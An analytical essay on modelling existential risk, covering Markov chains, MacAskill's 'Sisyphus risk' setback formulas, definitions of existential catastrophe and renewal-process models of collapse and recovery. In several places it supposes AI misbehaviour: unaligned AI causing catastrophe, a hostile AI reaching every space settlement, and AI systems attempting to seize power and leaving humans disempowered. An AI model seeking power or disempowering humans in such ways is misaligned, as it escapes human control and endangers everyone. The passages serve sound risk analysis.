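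This is enough to calculate the chance of reaching the stars, but it makes a billion years of contented farming and a billion years of tyranny count the same. It also makes an unrecoverable collapse hard to represent. If one collapse in ten leaves survivors who can never rebuild, a chain with a single preindustrial state can match this only by giving every preindustrial society a small chance of extinction each century, set so that one in ten dies out before it recovers. The eventual totals are then correct, but the chain implies that a society that has failed to rebuild for 100,000 years still has a 90% chance of doing so, the same as one that collapsed yesterday. Adding a separate state for unrecoverable collapses fixes this.

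Dystopia also makes it hard to date an existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime whose surveillance makes rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. The eruption causes the extinction, but they date the existential catastrophe to the regime's takeover, because after that it was only a matter of time before something wiped out humanity. In a Markov chain, the regime would be a transient state from which extinction is the only exit.

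*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, objects to sorting lasting outcomes into good and bad. An immortal dictator could give society almost any value between the best and the worst, depending on what the dictator wanted. Groups with different values might also divide up space and each use their share differently. A model with one good ending and one bad one can't represent the choice in one of the article's examples, where a world government would cut a 1% risk of extinction by bioterrorism to zero but permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5%. Minimising existential risk means accepting the government, even though humanity can expect 95% of the value of a free future with it and 99% without it.

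### Can security be lost?

Ord's definition of existential security requires existential risk to stay low, so a civilisation that has it can't lose it. If the risk rises again after ten thousand safe centuries, the civilisation was never secure. The drawback is that nobody could ever know that their civilisation had achieved existential security.

Arepo instead uses an observable milestone, which is having self-sustaining colonies in at least two star systems or some guarantee of getting them. Whether this state is absorbing is then an empirical question, and Arepo gives four reasons for treating it as if it were. First, the assumption keeps the model simple. Second, few conceivable threats could reach every settlement, and the survivors could repopulate any system that fell empty. Third, technologies able to destroy such a civilisation would probably have done so during the hundreds or thousands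 of years it took to spread. Fourth, civilisation could achieve vastly more if the universe contains no events that wipe out interstellar civilisations, so planners can concentrate on that case.

Arepo admits that a gamma-ray burst, a simultaneous collapse everywhere, a hostile AI or vacuum decay might still destroy an interstellar civilisation. The argument that civilisation has survived so far is reassuring about old technologies, but not about those still to be invented. The last reason is relevant to choosing between actions, but it isn't evidence that security would last.

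Tarsney examines a general worry of this kind, which he calls Weak Attractors. We may be able to change the state of the world a hundred years from now and yet make almost no difference to its state in a million years. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his work calls the later events responsible "exogenous nullifying events". A negative one might destroy a civilisation that we had saved, and a positive one might bring about a good future even though we had failed.

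A two-state chain shows how fast the influence fades. Suppose a secure civilisation has a chance a per century of being destroyed, and an empty Earth has a chance b per century of producing a new secure civilisation. If we make security one percentage point more likely today, the difference after n centuries is (1 − a − b)^n points. With a at 0.1% and b at zero, 37% of the difference remains after a hundred thousand years, and less than a hundredth of one percent after a million. If a and b are both above zero, neither state is absorbing, and the long-run chance of being in the secure state is b/(a + b) regardless of what anyone does now.

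### A setback with a 60% chance of recovery

If even a firmly established regime might fall, it is hard to say when a loss is permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider a regime that humanity has a slight chance of escaping. It seems wrong to deny that its takeover is an existential catastrophe, since we have the same reasons to prevent it as we would if escape were impossible. But if humanity does escape, the loss wasn't permanent.

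They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. If the regime takes over and the hope of escape later disappears, humanity has suffered two existential catastrophes, because each event removed most of the remaining expected value. If humanity escapes instead, that is an existential "eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value.

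Greaves examines this definition and the alternatives. The table applies them to a war after which civilisation has a 60% chance of recovering with its old prospects intact and a 40% chance of never rebuilding, in which case nearly all future value is lost.

| An existential catastrophe is ... | Does the war count? |
|---|---|
| the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth | No, because people survive |
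| the loss of a large fraction of the value the future would actually have had | Only if recovery fails, so nobody can tell yet |
| a drastic fall in the value of the best future still possible | No, because full recovery is possible |
| a drastic fall in expected value, assuming humanity acts as well as it can | No, if wise choices would ensure recovery |
| the loss of a large fraction of expected value | The loss is 40%, so it depends on what counts as large |

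Greaves thinks the extinction definition leaves out too much. She rejects the definition based on the best possible future because it would count a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown as harmless. She also rejects a definition that assumes ideal behaviour, since many of the feared outcomes are catastrophes because people don't behave ideally. She settles on the permanent loss of a large fraction of expected value, measured against immediate and painless extinction. The word "permanent" excludes a short episode of enormous suffering followed by a return to normal. She leaves the fraction deliberately vague. She suggests 90% but says that 50% would also be reasonable, and the loss from the war is smaller than either.

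The war in the first section's example falls short of an existential catastrophe only because the example assumes that civilisation will recover. The war sent civilisation back to the start of the time of perils and left it with 81% of its old chance of reaching security. If the chance of recovery is only 60%, civilisation keeps 0.6 × 0.81, or 49%, of its expected value. The loss is then 51%, which makes the same war an existential catastrophe by the 50% standard. A Markov model gives the size of the loss directly, so its user doesn't have to decide which losses count as existential catastrophes.

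Bad news can also lower expected value without doing any harm. In Greaves's example, AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows. When everybody else finds out, the value they expect from the future collapses, although the damage happened at the takeover. The same would be true if the survivors of the war discovered, a century later, that they had never had enough fuel to rebuild. Greaves proposes asking what would follow if we brought the event about while leaving its past causes unchanged, which is called counterfactual imaging. Discovering the fuel shortage wouldn't reduce the supply, so by this test the discovery isn't a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective probabilities, which avoid the problem because the real chance of recovery was already low before the discovery. Greaves finds that option reasonable but more complicated, since the chances depend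 on whether one describes the world in terms of physics, psychology or politics.

### Eleven ways to end and no way back

Huda's main model has one transient state, the world as it is, and eleven absorbing states, which cannot be left once entered. Each absorbing state is a different existential catastrophe with its own hazard rate. The model runs in continuous time, so a catastrophe can happen at any moment. Its inputs are Ord's 2020 estimates of existential risk over the following hundred years. These estimates are now dated, especially the one for AI, but they are used here to illustrate how such a model works.

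Ord gave unaligned AI a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He gave engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made risks 1 in 30 each, and other human-made risks 1 in 50. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each got 1 in 1,000, and the natural risks were smaller. Huda then chose, purely for demonstration, how each hazard changes over time. For example, the AI hazard doubles every five years, while the nuclear hazard peaks around 2050.

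The total risk over the century is 17.8%, a little above Ord's own rounded figure of one in six. This total is 1 minus the product of the chances of escaping each of the eleven catastrophes. Adding the eleven estimates would give about 19%, which is too high because only one of these catastrophes can come first.

For the same reason, removing a risk lowers the total by less than the size of that risk. Nuclear war had a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation, but removing it lowers the total only from 17.85% to 17.76%, a drop of 0.08 percentage points. In 17.8% of the cases where nuclear war would have ended civilisation, one of the other ten catastrophes would strike within the century anyway. The reduction is therefore 0.1% multiplied by the 82.2% chance of avoiding the other ten.

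Timing also matters. Nuclear war and climate change each have a 0.1% risk when considered alone, but nuclear war is slightly more likely to be the catastrophe that happens. This is because its hazard peaks early, before another catastrophe is likely to have happened, while climate risk comes mostly near the end of the century.

This model includes nuclear war only as a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe. It has no state for a war that destroyed most cities and left people to rebuild over several centuries. Huda suggests adding "elevated states", such as a world three degrees warmer, that make catastrophe more likely without being catastrophes themselves. These states would work like sickness in the patient model, where people can recover, fall ill again and run the same risk of death each time.

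## Repeated runs: the chance of eventual failure

In December 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill posted a draft for comment that presents a simple model in which a setback returns civilisation to the time of perils. He calls the extra existential risk from setbacks "Sisyphus risk", after the king in Greek myth who had to push a boulder up a hill for ever.

MacAskill thinks that even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people, leaving eight million survivors, the chance of eventually regaining today's technology would be well over 95%. But a civilisation that recovered this far would presumably go on to develop advanced AI, and would then have to keep control of it. If humanity had already managed this before the catastrophe, it would have to face the same risk again.

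### One setback

In the simplest version, civilisation can suffer at most one setback. Existential catastrophe can happen in the first run, with probability p. It can also happen in the rerun, but only if civilisation survives the first run (1 − p), then suffers a setback (q), and then fails in the second run (p2). The total risk is therefore

p + (1 − p) × q × p2.

MacAskill takes Ord's 2020 estimate of one in six, or about 17%, for both p and p2, and supposes for illustration that q is 10%. The rerun then adds 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or 1.4 percentage points, which brings the total to 18.4%. When p and p2 are equal and small, the total is close to p(1 + q), so a 10% chance of a setback raises the risk by about a tenth of its original value.

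### Any number of setbacks

The second run could also end in a setback, and so could the third. If p and q are the same in every run, a civilisation that has just been thrown back has the same chance of eventual failure as one on its first attempt. Calling that chance E, we get

E = p + (1 − p)qE.

The first term covers failure in the present run. The second is the chance of a setback, (1 − p)q, multiplied by the chance of failing at some point after it. Moving the terms with E to one side gives

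E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q).

The expected number of runs, N, follows from the same reasoning. There is always one run, and with probability (1 − p)q an expected N more follow, so N = 1 + (1 − p)qN, which gives N = 1/(1 − (1 − p)q). E is therefore p times the expected number of runs. The table uses a first-run risk of 17%.

| Setback probability (q) | Total risk with at most one setback | Total risk with any number of setbacks | Expected runs |
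|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 18.4% | 18.5% | 1.09 |
| 50% | 24.1% | 29.1% | 1.71 |
| 90% | 29.7% | 67.2% | 3.95 |
| 99% | 31.0% | 95.3% | 5.61 |

When the chance of a setback is no more than about 10%, it hardly matters whether the model allows one setback or many, because a second is so unlikely, but at 90% it matters a great deal.

A setback leads to another run, so the eventual outcome depends only on how often runs end in catastrophe compared with how often they end in security. At q = 50%, 17% of runs end in catastrophe and 41.5% in security, so the chance of eventual catastrophe is 17 out of 58.5, or 29%. Raising q reduces the share of runs that end in security without changing the share that end in catastrophe. Compared with no setbacks, a setback probability of 50% doubles the odds of eventual catastrophe against security, 90% multiplies them by ten, and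 99% by a hundred.

As q approaches 1, E also approaches 1 for any p above zero, because security becomes so rare. With a first-run risk of 1% and a setback probability of 99%, the chance of eventual catastrophe is about 50%. The cycle still ends, as Bostrom argued. Even if every run that avoided catastrophe ended in a setback, the expected number of runs would be 1/p, or about six when p is 17%.

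MacAskill suggests multiplying p by 1/(1 − q) as a shortcut when p is small, but p must also be small compared with 1 − q. At p = 17% and q = 90%, the shortcut would give a risk of 170%.

The recursion also assumes that civilisation always recovers from a setback eventually. If one setback in twenty were permanent, the total risk would rise from 18.5% to 18.9% at q = 10%, and from 29.1% to 31.5% at q = 50%. So MacAskill's results don't depend much on whether the chance of recovery is 95% or 100%. Strictly, a permanent setback is an existential catastrophe and belongs in p.

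In a comment collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt describes the practical implications as "directionally correct, but maybe not a huge deal". That fairly describes the increase from 17% to 18.5%, which is well within anybody's uncertainty about the 17%. But those 1.5 points are nearly half of Ord's 3.3% estimate for engineered pandemics, and at q = 50%, setbacks add 12 points, more than Ord's estimate for AI.

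### How bad is a setback?

We can also compare the loss from a setback with the loss from extinction. Suppose that civilisation has survived the dangerous arrival of advanced AI and now has a chance S of reaching existential security. Extinction would reduce that chance to zero, a loss of S. A setback would mean facing the danger again, with probability p2 of failing. If civilisation survived, its chance of reaching security would again be S. The setback therefore reduces its chance from S to (1 − p2)S, a loss of p2 × S, which is p2 times the loss from extinction.

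With a rerun risk of 17%, a setback is about a sixth as bad as extinction for the long-run future. If setbacks are more than six times as likely as extinction, they do more damage in total. S needn't be 1, because civilisation could suffer another setback after the rerun. When p is 17% and q is 10%, S is about 98%, and a setback lowers it to about 81%.

The calculation leaves out the time lost and the suffering of people who live through the collapse. It also assumes that a civilisation that reaches security after a setback has as good a future as one that reached it directly. MacAskill suspects this is too generous, because today's world is unusually liberal and democratic and a rebuilt one might not be. He grants that this argument isn't very strong and that people have obvious reasons to be biased towards it. By comparison, he calls the problem of rerunning the time of perils "very crisp".

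In a comment collected in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, Ord reaches the same result by starting from V, the expected value of a world that has completed the transition to superintelligence. If the transition carries a 10% existential risk, the world before it is worth 0.90V, so a setback from after the transition to before it reduces expected value by a tenth of V. Ord concludes that preventing setbacks becomes more important the further civilisation has come through the time of perils.

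A setback before the transition is much less serious on this measure. Civilisation has to face the danger once whether or not the setback happens, so if the rerun risk p2 equals p, the only loss is time. If the setback comes partway through the transition, when the remaining risk is a, it does (p2 − a)/(1 − a) times as much damage as extinction would. With a rerun risk of 17% and 8% still ahead, this is about 10%. The war in the first section, which did 19% as much damage as extinction would have, came after two of the three dangerous centuries had passed.

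One reader of MacAskill's draft applied this to climate change. A society with superintelligent AI would almost certainly solve climate change, so if climate change ever causes a collapse, it will probably do so before the transition to superintelligence. Such a collapse would not add to the number of times humanity has to develop superintelligence safely. Nuclear war is different because several rival powers might still have nuclear weapons after the transition.

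### Nuclear war with reruns

Nuclear war is also MacAskill's main example of how the model can change the ranking of risks. Ord estimated the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1%. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a nuclear war after the arrival of advanced AI causes a setback, and that the rerun carries a 10% existential risk. This adds 0.5 percentage points, bringing the total risk from nuclear war to 0.6%, six times Ord's estimate.

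For engineered pandemics, he supposes a 10% chance of a setback and the same rerun risk, which adds one percentage point to Ord's 3.3% estimate. This is a larger absolute increase than for nuclear war, but a much smaller proportional one. The model raises estimated risk the most, proportionally, for dangers that are far more likely to set civilisation back than to end it.

The nuclear example depends heavily on the 5%, which is fifty times the direct risk. But the rerun would still matter if that number were much lower. At 1%, it would add 0.1%, making the total double the direct risk. It also makes little difference if the 5% applies only to futures in which humanity has survived a first run with 17% risk, because the rerun then adds 0.4% instead of 0.5%.

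The calculation also depends on MacAskill's reading of Ord's estimates as mainly covering outcomes close to extinction. If Ord had already allowed for some of the long-run harm from recoverable wars, adding the rerun would count that harm twice. The example probabilities work as separate illustrations but not as one forecast, because a 10% chance of a setback from pandemics and a 5% chance from nuclear war come to more than the 10% that MacAskill earlier gave to setbacks of every kind.

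### How far back is far enough?

All these numbers depend on which catastrophes count as setbacks. MacAskill counts any that return civilisation to the technological level of at least a hundred years earlier. This measures how far technology falls, not how long recovery takes. People who knew that electricity and vaccines were possible might make up a hundred years of progress in fifty, or they might need several centuries because so few were left.

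Cotton-Barratt suggests ten years as a better threshold, because losing even ten years could mean repeating much of the time of perils, and he thinks catastrophes of that size are more likely. A lower threshold raises q. It also counts many catastrophes that leave most of civilisation intact, so one would have to ask what each of them had set back. Cotton-Barratt accepts this extra work as something "that can just be faced".

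A commenter, OscarD, pointed out that no fixed number of years can quite separate the setbacks that force a rerun from those that don't, because timing matters too. Suppose that people learn to build safe superintelligence in 2040. A hundred-year setback in 2060 returns the world to the technology of 1960, so it must face the danger again. The same setback in 2160 returns it to the technology of 2060, which includes the solution. Even a ten-year setback forces a rerun if it happens in 2045, though not if it happens in 2055.

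OscarD proposes defining a setback, in a simple model, as a catastrophe that destroys every aligned superintelligence. This definition fits the formula better, because q is meant to be the chance that civilisation has to repeat the danger. It is less suitable if AI is not the only danger. A society might keep its AI systems but lose its defences against engineered pathogens. It would then have to repeat part of the time of perils without having had a setback in OscarD's sense.

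Losing the systems also may not mean losing the ability to build them safely. Matt Putz, a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, expects survivors to invest heavily in recovering what the old civilisation knew. How much knowledge survives affects p2 as well as q.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines civilisational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the capacities that sustain today's global civilisation, and gives no numerical threshold. Under this definition, a collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable. The definition suits a discussion of how societies break down, but a modeller who wants a value for q still has to decide which collapses lead to a rerun.

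The end of the first run also needs a definition. MacAskill originally ended it at "robust existential security", for example stable aligned superintelligence and reasonably good global governance. Cotton-Barratt objected that this is much more demanding than developing advanced AI, and that the arguments for expecting later catastrophes are much weaker once a civilisation has achieved it. A civilisation with robust existential security can't, by definition, be thrown back into danger.

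MacAskill accepted the correction. In his simple model, the first run should end when people have solved how to align even superintelligent AI, a point he placed before good global governance. The model then has an interval between the end of the danger from AI and the arrival of security, and q is the chance of a setback during that interval. Cotton-Barratt doubts that alignment will come first. If good governance does, the interval could be short or might not exist.

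The length of the interval matters because q accumulates over time. For q to reach 10%, the hazard of a setback would have to average about 0.2% a year over fifty years, or about 2% a year over five. Someone who expects advanced AI to bring lasting safety quickly can therefore think the early years will be quite dangerous and still give q a low value.

### Catastrophes after superintelligence

MacAskill describes several ways a civilisation with advanced AI might still collapse. AI could make it easy to design pathogens before adequate defences exist. Even a very deadly pathogen would not easily reach submarine crews, remote islanders and researchers in Antarctica, so he thinks the most likely result of the worst pandemics is the collapse of society rather than extinction. An arms race driven by AI could greatly enlarge nuclear arsenals before a war, but people in New Zealand or parts of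 South America might survive the war and the cold that followed. Humans might also defeat a coalition of AI systems trying to seize power, but only after a struggle that wrecked the electricity grid and other infrastructure.

In his most speculative route, which involves no violence, people ban advanced AI after some frightening near misses, while falling birth rates gradually leave too few workers to maintain complex industries. By 2400, a few hundred million people might be living with simple technology. One reader doubted that fertility decline could do this, since groups with high birth rates would eventually replace those that had stopped having children. That seems a good objection to permanent decline, but it's weaker against a decline of a few centuries, which would be long enough for industries to disappear.

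Many people expect aligned superintelligence to rule out all of these, as in the argument Bernard examines. If it did so quickly, q would be tiny, and the repeated-run model would give almost the same answer as the single-hurdle model.

MacAskill thinks this overestimates how quickly and completely such protection would arrive. Several governments or companies might control superintelligent systems while remaining rivals. Their systems might improve detection of new diseases but also make biological weapons cheaper and let wars escalate faster. A single AI that everybody trusted to overrule national governments would prevent most disasters, but nobody can count on having one within a few decades.

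One reader welcomed this argument but said the draft made the point "without making much of a case for it". Ord replied that the opposite assumption had often frustrated him over the past twenty years, and that he couldn't remember any good piece about it. He suggests that the assumption may come partly from an early plan of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, to build a superintelligent sovereign, which would have dealt with the other risks if it had worked. People may have kept the conclusion after giving up the plan. That would explain the assumption without showing that it is false, and neither side seems to have argued the point in much detail.

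It is also unclear whether concentrating power would help. MacAskill argues that q would be lower if one broadly trusted coalition controlled the leading AI system, because fewer actors could start a global war, though he worries about abuse of that power. One reader replied that trying to create such a coalition might cause the war, because nuclear-armed rivals might strike first if one country were about to gain permanent control, even if they expected it to rule kindly. Another reader thought that a world government with no foreign enemies might treat its people worse and provoke unrest. MacAskill and the first reader could both be right, in which case the danger would rise as power became concentrated and might fall afterwards.

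### Robots and other planets

A more specific challenge to the 10% figure is that a pandemic can't kill AI systems and robots, as Davidson points out in a comment collected in *All of Tom_Davidson's Comments + Replies*. They don't need farms, only mining and some source of energy, and a few AI systems could preserve the practical expertise of almost every profession. A pandemic that caused a setback would therefore probably have to happen before AI and robotics reached human level, which leaves much less time for it.

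He also thinks survivors could probably save a superintelligent system by keeping its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. For the first couple of decades, they could run the system on existing computers and ask it how to store the weights for longer and maintain the minimum of hardware.

These objections are strong for pandemics, provided that robots already do enough of the work to keep power stations and mines running without people. A society with brilliant AI but few robots would still depend on human workers. The objections are weaker for nuclear war, which destroys machines as well as people, and for a failed AI takeover, after which the survivors might not want to switch the systems back on. A deliberate ban on AI would also remove the help that Davidson has in mind. So robotics could greatly reduce the contribution of pandemics to q while leaving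 the other contributions much as they were.

A working robot economy would not guarantee the survivors a good future either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that even a recoverable collapse could coincide with permanent disempowerment, in which humans lose control of their future. If most people died and AI systems kept industry going, technology might never regress, but the survivors might not direct it. In the model, that outcome would count towards p, not q.

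One reader suggested, as Sagan had, that settling space is another way to make q small. If two settlements each have a 10% chance of collapsing and the risks are independent, the chance that both collapse is 1%. With a third such settlement, the chance that all three collapse is 0.1%. The calculation doesn't hold if a hostile AI can reach every settlement, as Thorstad fears it could reach Mars.

Another reader thought that settlements able to survive without help might take a long time to build after advanced AI arrives, especially if people can't soon copy their minds into computers. MacAskill agreed. He estimated that civilisation could double its energy use about forty times before it needed to leave the solar system. This would take forty years even at one doubling a year, and about 1,400 years at 2% annual growth.

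This is a rough guide at best, because a civilisation could send out settlers long before it ran short of energy at home. Colonies within the solar system might also be enough for civilisation to survive a pandemic or a nuclear war on Earth. But until they could make their own medicines, machine parts and computer chips, a collapse on Earth would eventually make them collapse too.

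## Setbacks in time: renewal processes

The formulas in p and q count runs but leave out how long each one takes. Time matters because a civilisation exposed for longer has more chances to collapse or die out, and because a collapse may undo centuries of progress towards safety. Renewal theory is the branch of probability that handles such durations, and engineers use it to plan when to replace machines that wear out.

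### Starting afresh

*Renewal Processes* (Ma, 2026) defines a renewal process as one that counts events when the waits between them are independent and all follow the same probability distribution. The time of the nth event is the sum of the first n waits. An example is replacing a light bulb whenever it burns out. Some bulbs last longer than others, but they all come from the same factory, and how long one lasts has no effect on the next.

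The waits can follow almost any distribution. The best-known special case is the Poisson process, in which the hazard is constant, so an old bulb is no more likely to fail than a new one. But the hazard can also rise or fall with age. In a renewal process, the odds may depend on how long the present run has lasted, though not on earlier runs. The perils table in the first section doesn't allow this, because in a Markov chain of that kind the odds don't depend on how long civilisation has been in its present state.

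In a model with setbacks, each renewal is the start of a new time of perils after a recovery. Unlike the light bulbs, any run of civilisation may be the last. IISc's *Lecture-06* calls a renewal process recurrent if every wait for the next renewal is certain to be finite, and transient if it isn't. In a transient process, also known as a terminating one, the probabilities of the finite waits add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance that no further renewal comes. If each run has a one in seven chance of leading to another, there is a 14% chance of a second run and a 2% chance of a third.

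*On discrete-time arrival processes and related random motions* (2024) adds an intermediate class, in which the number of events may be finite or infinite. One example is a renewal process that stops when some independent event happens, if that event might never happen. Bostrom's cycle of collapse and recovery may likewise stop or go on for ever if its chance of ending halves each time.

### Danger by the century and danger by the step

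State risk accumulates for as long as civilisation stays in some condition, while transition risk comes from passing between conditions. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which calls transition risks "step risks". Asteroids are a state risk, since one is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Taking twice as long over a transition doesn't generally double its risk.

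*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of the first superintelligent AI as a transition risk. The total risk jumps when the AI arrives and then stops rising, either because a catastrophe has happened or because the AI prevents all later ones. Delaying its arrival leaves more time for state risks to accumulate and for other dangerous transitions to come first. MacAskill disputes the assumption that the total risk stops rising after the AI arrives.

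A setback increases state risk only if it lengthens the total time civilisation spends in danger. It increases transition risk only if civilisation has to repeat a transition it had already survived, as in MacAskill's model.

The risk of a repeat also depends on how fast civilisation rebuilds. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a return to 1949 carried a risk of about 4% if recovery took as long as the first time. All of this was state risk, which builds up with the time spent at each level of technology, so a civilisation that rebuilt twice as fast would face a risk of only about 2%. But the same 4% could have been transition risk, which comes from the advances themselves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model transition risk by making the hazard proportional to the speed of technological progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, each advance carries a fixed risk however fast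 it comes, as in the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, and the repeat still carries a 4% risk. If ζ is 2, rebuilding at double speed roughly doubles the risk.

The EA Forum page infers that most existential risk comes from transitions, since human-made risks are far larger than natural ones and some of them, especially AI, look like transition risks. That seems too quick, because some human-made risks persist. The danger of nuclear war, for example, lasts as long as the arsenals do. It is better to ask of each danger whether it ends once a society has got past it.

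### When collapses drop out

The first model covers state risk. It assumes that a civilisation in the time of perils reaches safety at a rate s per century, goes extinct at a rate e, and collapses at a rate c. A rate of 0.1 per century means about a 1% chance per decade. After a collapse, the survivors have a chance R of recovering and starting again. Otherwise they die out or never rebuild.

With constant rates, the chance that a particular event comes first is its own rate divided by the sum of all three. Let P be the chance of eventually reaching safety. By the same reasoning as for repeated runs,

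P = s/(s + e + c) + [c/(s + e + c)] × R × P.

Solving for P gives

P = s / (s + e + c(1 − R)).

Collapses without recovery act like extra extinctions, at a rate of c(1 − R). The others do not appear in the formula. If recovery is certain, R is 1, and the chance of success is s/(s + e) however often civilisation collapses.

If s is 0.5, e and c are both 0.1, and civilisation always recovers from collapse, the chance of success is 0.5/0.6, or 83%. It would be the same if collapses never happened or happened ten times as often. If only nine in ten collapses ended in recovery, the chance would be 82%, and if none did, 71%. With a collapse rate of 1 per century, it would be 71% even if nine in ten collapses ended in recovery, because collapses would be ten times as frequent.

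In MacAskill's formula, by contrast, setbacks raise the chance of eventual failure, because they can undo a transition that civilisation has already completed. With constant rates, there is no such progress to undo. A society that has spent three centuries in the time of perils is no closer to safety than one that has just entered it. A collapse therefore returns it to an equally good position, and if the dark age itself carries no risk of extinction, the total time spent in danger is the same on average.

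The two models can be linked through the setback probability q. Suppose that after civilisation survives a transition, lasting security arrives at a rate u, while collapses still arrive at a rate c. If nothing else can happen, q is c/(c + u). For q to be 10%, security must arrive at nine times the rate of collapse.

### Safety that takes uninterrupted time

Progress towards safety may instead be cumulative. Perhaps a society must build up its defences, its institutions and its settlements on other worlds for T centuries, and a collapse destroys the lot. The chance of getting through T centuries with neither an extinction nor a collapse is

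a = e^(−(e + c)T),

where the first e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and the one in brackets is the extinction rate. With both rates at 0.1 and T at 2, a is 67%. The other 33% of runs fail, and since the two rates are equal, half of the failures are collapses. A civilisation that always recovers therefore has a chance P = 0.67 + 0.165P of eventual success, which gives P = 80%. In general,

P = a / [1 − R(1 − a)c/(e + c)].

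If there were no collapses, the chance would be 82%. The table compares the two accounts of how safety arrives.

| How civilisation reaches safety | No collapses | Collapses, with certain recovery | Every collapse is final |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, at a rate of 0.5 per century | 83% | 83% | 71% |
| After 2 uninterrupted centuries | 82% | 80% | 67% |
| After 5 uninterrupted centuries | 61% | 54% | 37% |
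| After 10 uninterrupted centuries | 37% | 24% | 14% |

The first two rows have the same average wait for safety, two centuries, if nothing interrupts it. They differ only in whether a collapse wipes out progress. At these rates, the damage is small when safety takes two centuries, because most civilisations get through without a collapse and those that collapse early lose little. When safety takes ten centuries, recoverable collapses reduce the chance of success by about a third. More frequent collapses also do more damage. With T at 2 and a collapse rate of 1 per century, the chance of success falls to 58%, even though every collapse ends in recovery.

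The extinction rate is constant while civilisation is in danger, so the chance of extinction is that rate multiplied by the average time in danger. If civilisation needs two centuries to reach safety and there are no collapses, the average is 1.81 centuries, because some civilisations die out before the two centuries are up. Recoverable collapses raise the average to 1.97 centuries. At a risk of 0.1 per century, those sixteen extra years lower the chance of survival from 82% to 80%.

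### Can a collapse improve the odds?

Both cases follow from a general result in Belan (2017), *Restart could optimize the probability of success in a Bernoulli trial*. The result applies to any process that ends in success or failure and that random interruptions send back to the start. The chance of eventual success is the chance of succeeding before an interruption, divided by the chance of either succeeding or failing before one. In the example with constant rates, this is 5/7 divided by 6/7, or 83%. With two uninterrupted centuries, it is 67% divided by 83.5%, or 80%.

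Belan also shows that occasional interruptions raise the chance of success if successful runs are shorter than the average run, and lower it if they are longer, because longer runs are more likely to be interrupted. When all the rates are constant, successful and failed runs are equally long on average, so interruptions make no difference. When safety takes two full centuries, every successful run is longer than every failed one, so interruptions lower the chance of success.

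Belan's example is a searcher that moves at random and may die before finding its target. Without restarts, it sometimes strays so far that it is very unlikely to return. Sending it back to the start cuts these excursions short, but doing so too often leaves it too little time to reach the target. *First passage under stochastic resetting in an interval*, a 2018 paper on a particle that can leave an interval at either end, likewise concludes that a well-chosen rate of restarts can favour one exit over the other.

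Collapses could make civilisation more likely to reach safety. Suppose that half of all runs go well, reaching safety at a rate of 1 per century, while the other half end up in a permanent standoff between hostile powers and never reach it. Extinction occurs at a rate of 0.1 per century in both. Without collapses, 45% of civilisations reach safety. If collapses also occur at 0.1 per century, and civilisation always recovers to begin a new run with an even chance of going well, the share rises to 59%. The collapses cut short some runs that were going well, but they also end standoffs that would otherwise have lasted until extinction.

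I don't think this is a reason to welcome a collapse. The numbers are invented, a real collapse could kill billions of people, and the survivors might well rebuild the same rivalries. But the example shows that the sign of the effect depends on how success is spread over time, which a model with only p and q can't represent.

The length of the dark age has no effect on any of these probabilities. Belan finds that the conclusions hold if each restart involves a random delay. *Choosing restart strategy at partial knowledge of process statistics*, a 2023 paper on the same theory, specifies that the delay must be uncorrelated with the outcome. That condition is doubtful for civilisation, because a longer dark age allows more time for survivors to lose books and skills and for a natural disaster to wipe them out.

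### The duty cycle

Long dark ages affect a civilisation's duty cycle, the share of its lifespan in which it is technologically active. The standard way to calculate it is with the renewal-reward theorem, which applies to a renewal process that never ends and has a reward attached to each cycle. In the long run, the average reward per year is the average reward per cycle divided by the average length of a cycle. If each active year counts as a reward of 1, this long-run average is the duty cycle.

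If half of all cycles have 100 active years followed by 100 dormant ones, and the other half have 500 active years followed by 100 dormant ones, then the average cycle has 300 active years and lasts 400. The duty cycle is therefore 75%. Averaging the active shares of the two types, 50% and 83%, gives 67%, which is too low because the longer cycles fill more of history and should count for more.

The theorem applies only if the cycles go on for ever. If the process ends, the active share of all time tends to zero if civilisation dies out, or to one if it reaches security. A high duty cycle also does not imply a good chance of survival. Suppose a civilisation never reaches security and faces an extinction rate of 0.1 per century, but only while it is active. It will have ten active centuries on average, whatever its duty cycle. Lowering the duty cycle from 100% to 50% spreads those centuries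 over two thousand years instead of one thousand.

### Ten simulated futures

In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulate duty cycles for ten possible futures. They work at the Blue Marble Space Institute of Science and are interested in both the future of the Earth and the search for civilisations elsewhere.

Each simulation covers 1,000 years in one-year steps and follows two quantities, technological capacity and a stock of resources. Technological capacity starts at 1. In every active year it rises by a fixed amount, while the stock falls by a fixed amount. A collapse happens when the stock runs out, but it can also happen at random, with a fixed yearly probability that Blanco and colleagues call the existential hazard rate.

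When civilisation collapses, the stock drops to zero and only a set fraction of technological capacity survives. A dormant period follows, during which nothing grows or shrinks. It lasts 20 to 100 years in the scenarios where collapse is possible. The stock then returns to a fixed fraction of its original size, called the recovery fraction, and the next cycle begins. Civilisation counts as active whenever the stock is above zero.

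The ten scenarios come from earlier work by Haqq-Misra and others, who described ways the world might look in a thousand years. The scenarios differ in who governs, how scarce resources are, and how centralised society is. Dividing each stock by the yearly depletion gives the length of a run if no random collapse ends it early.

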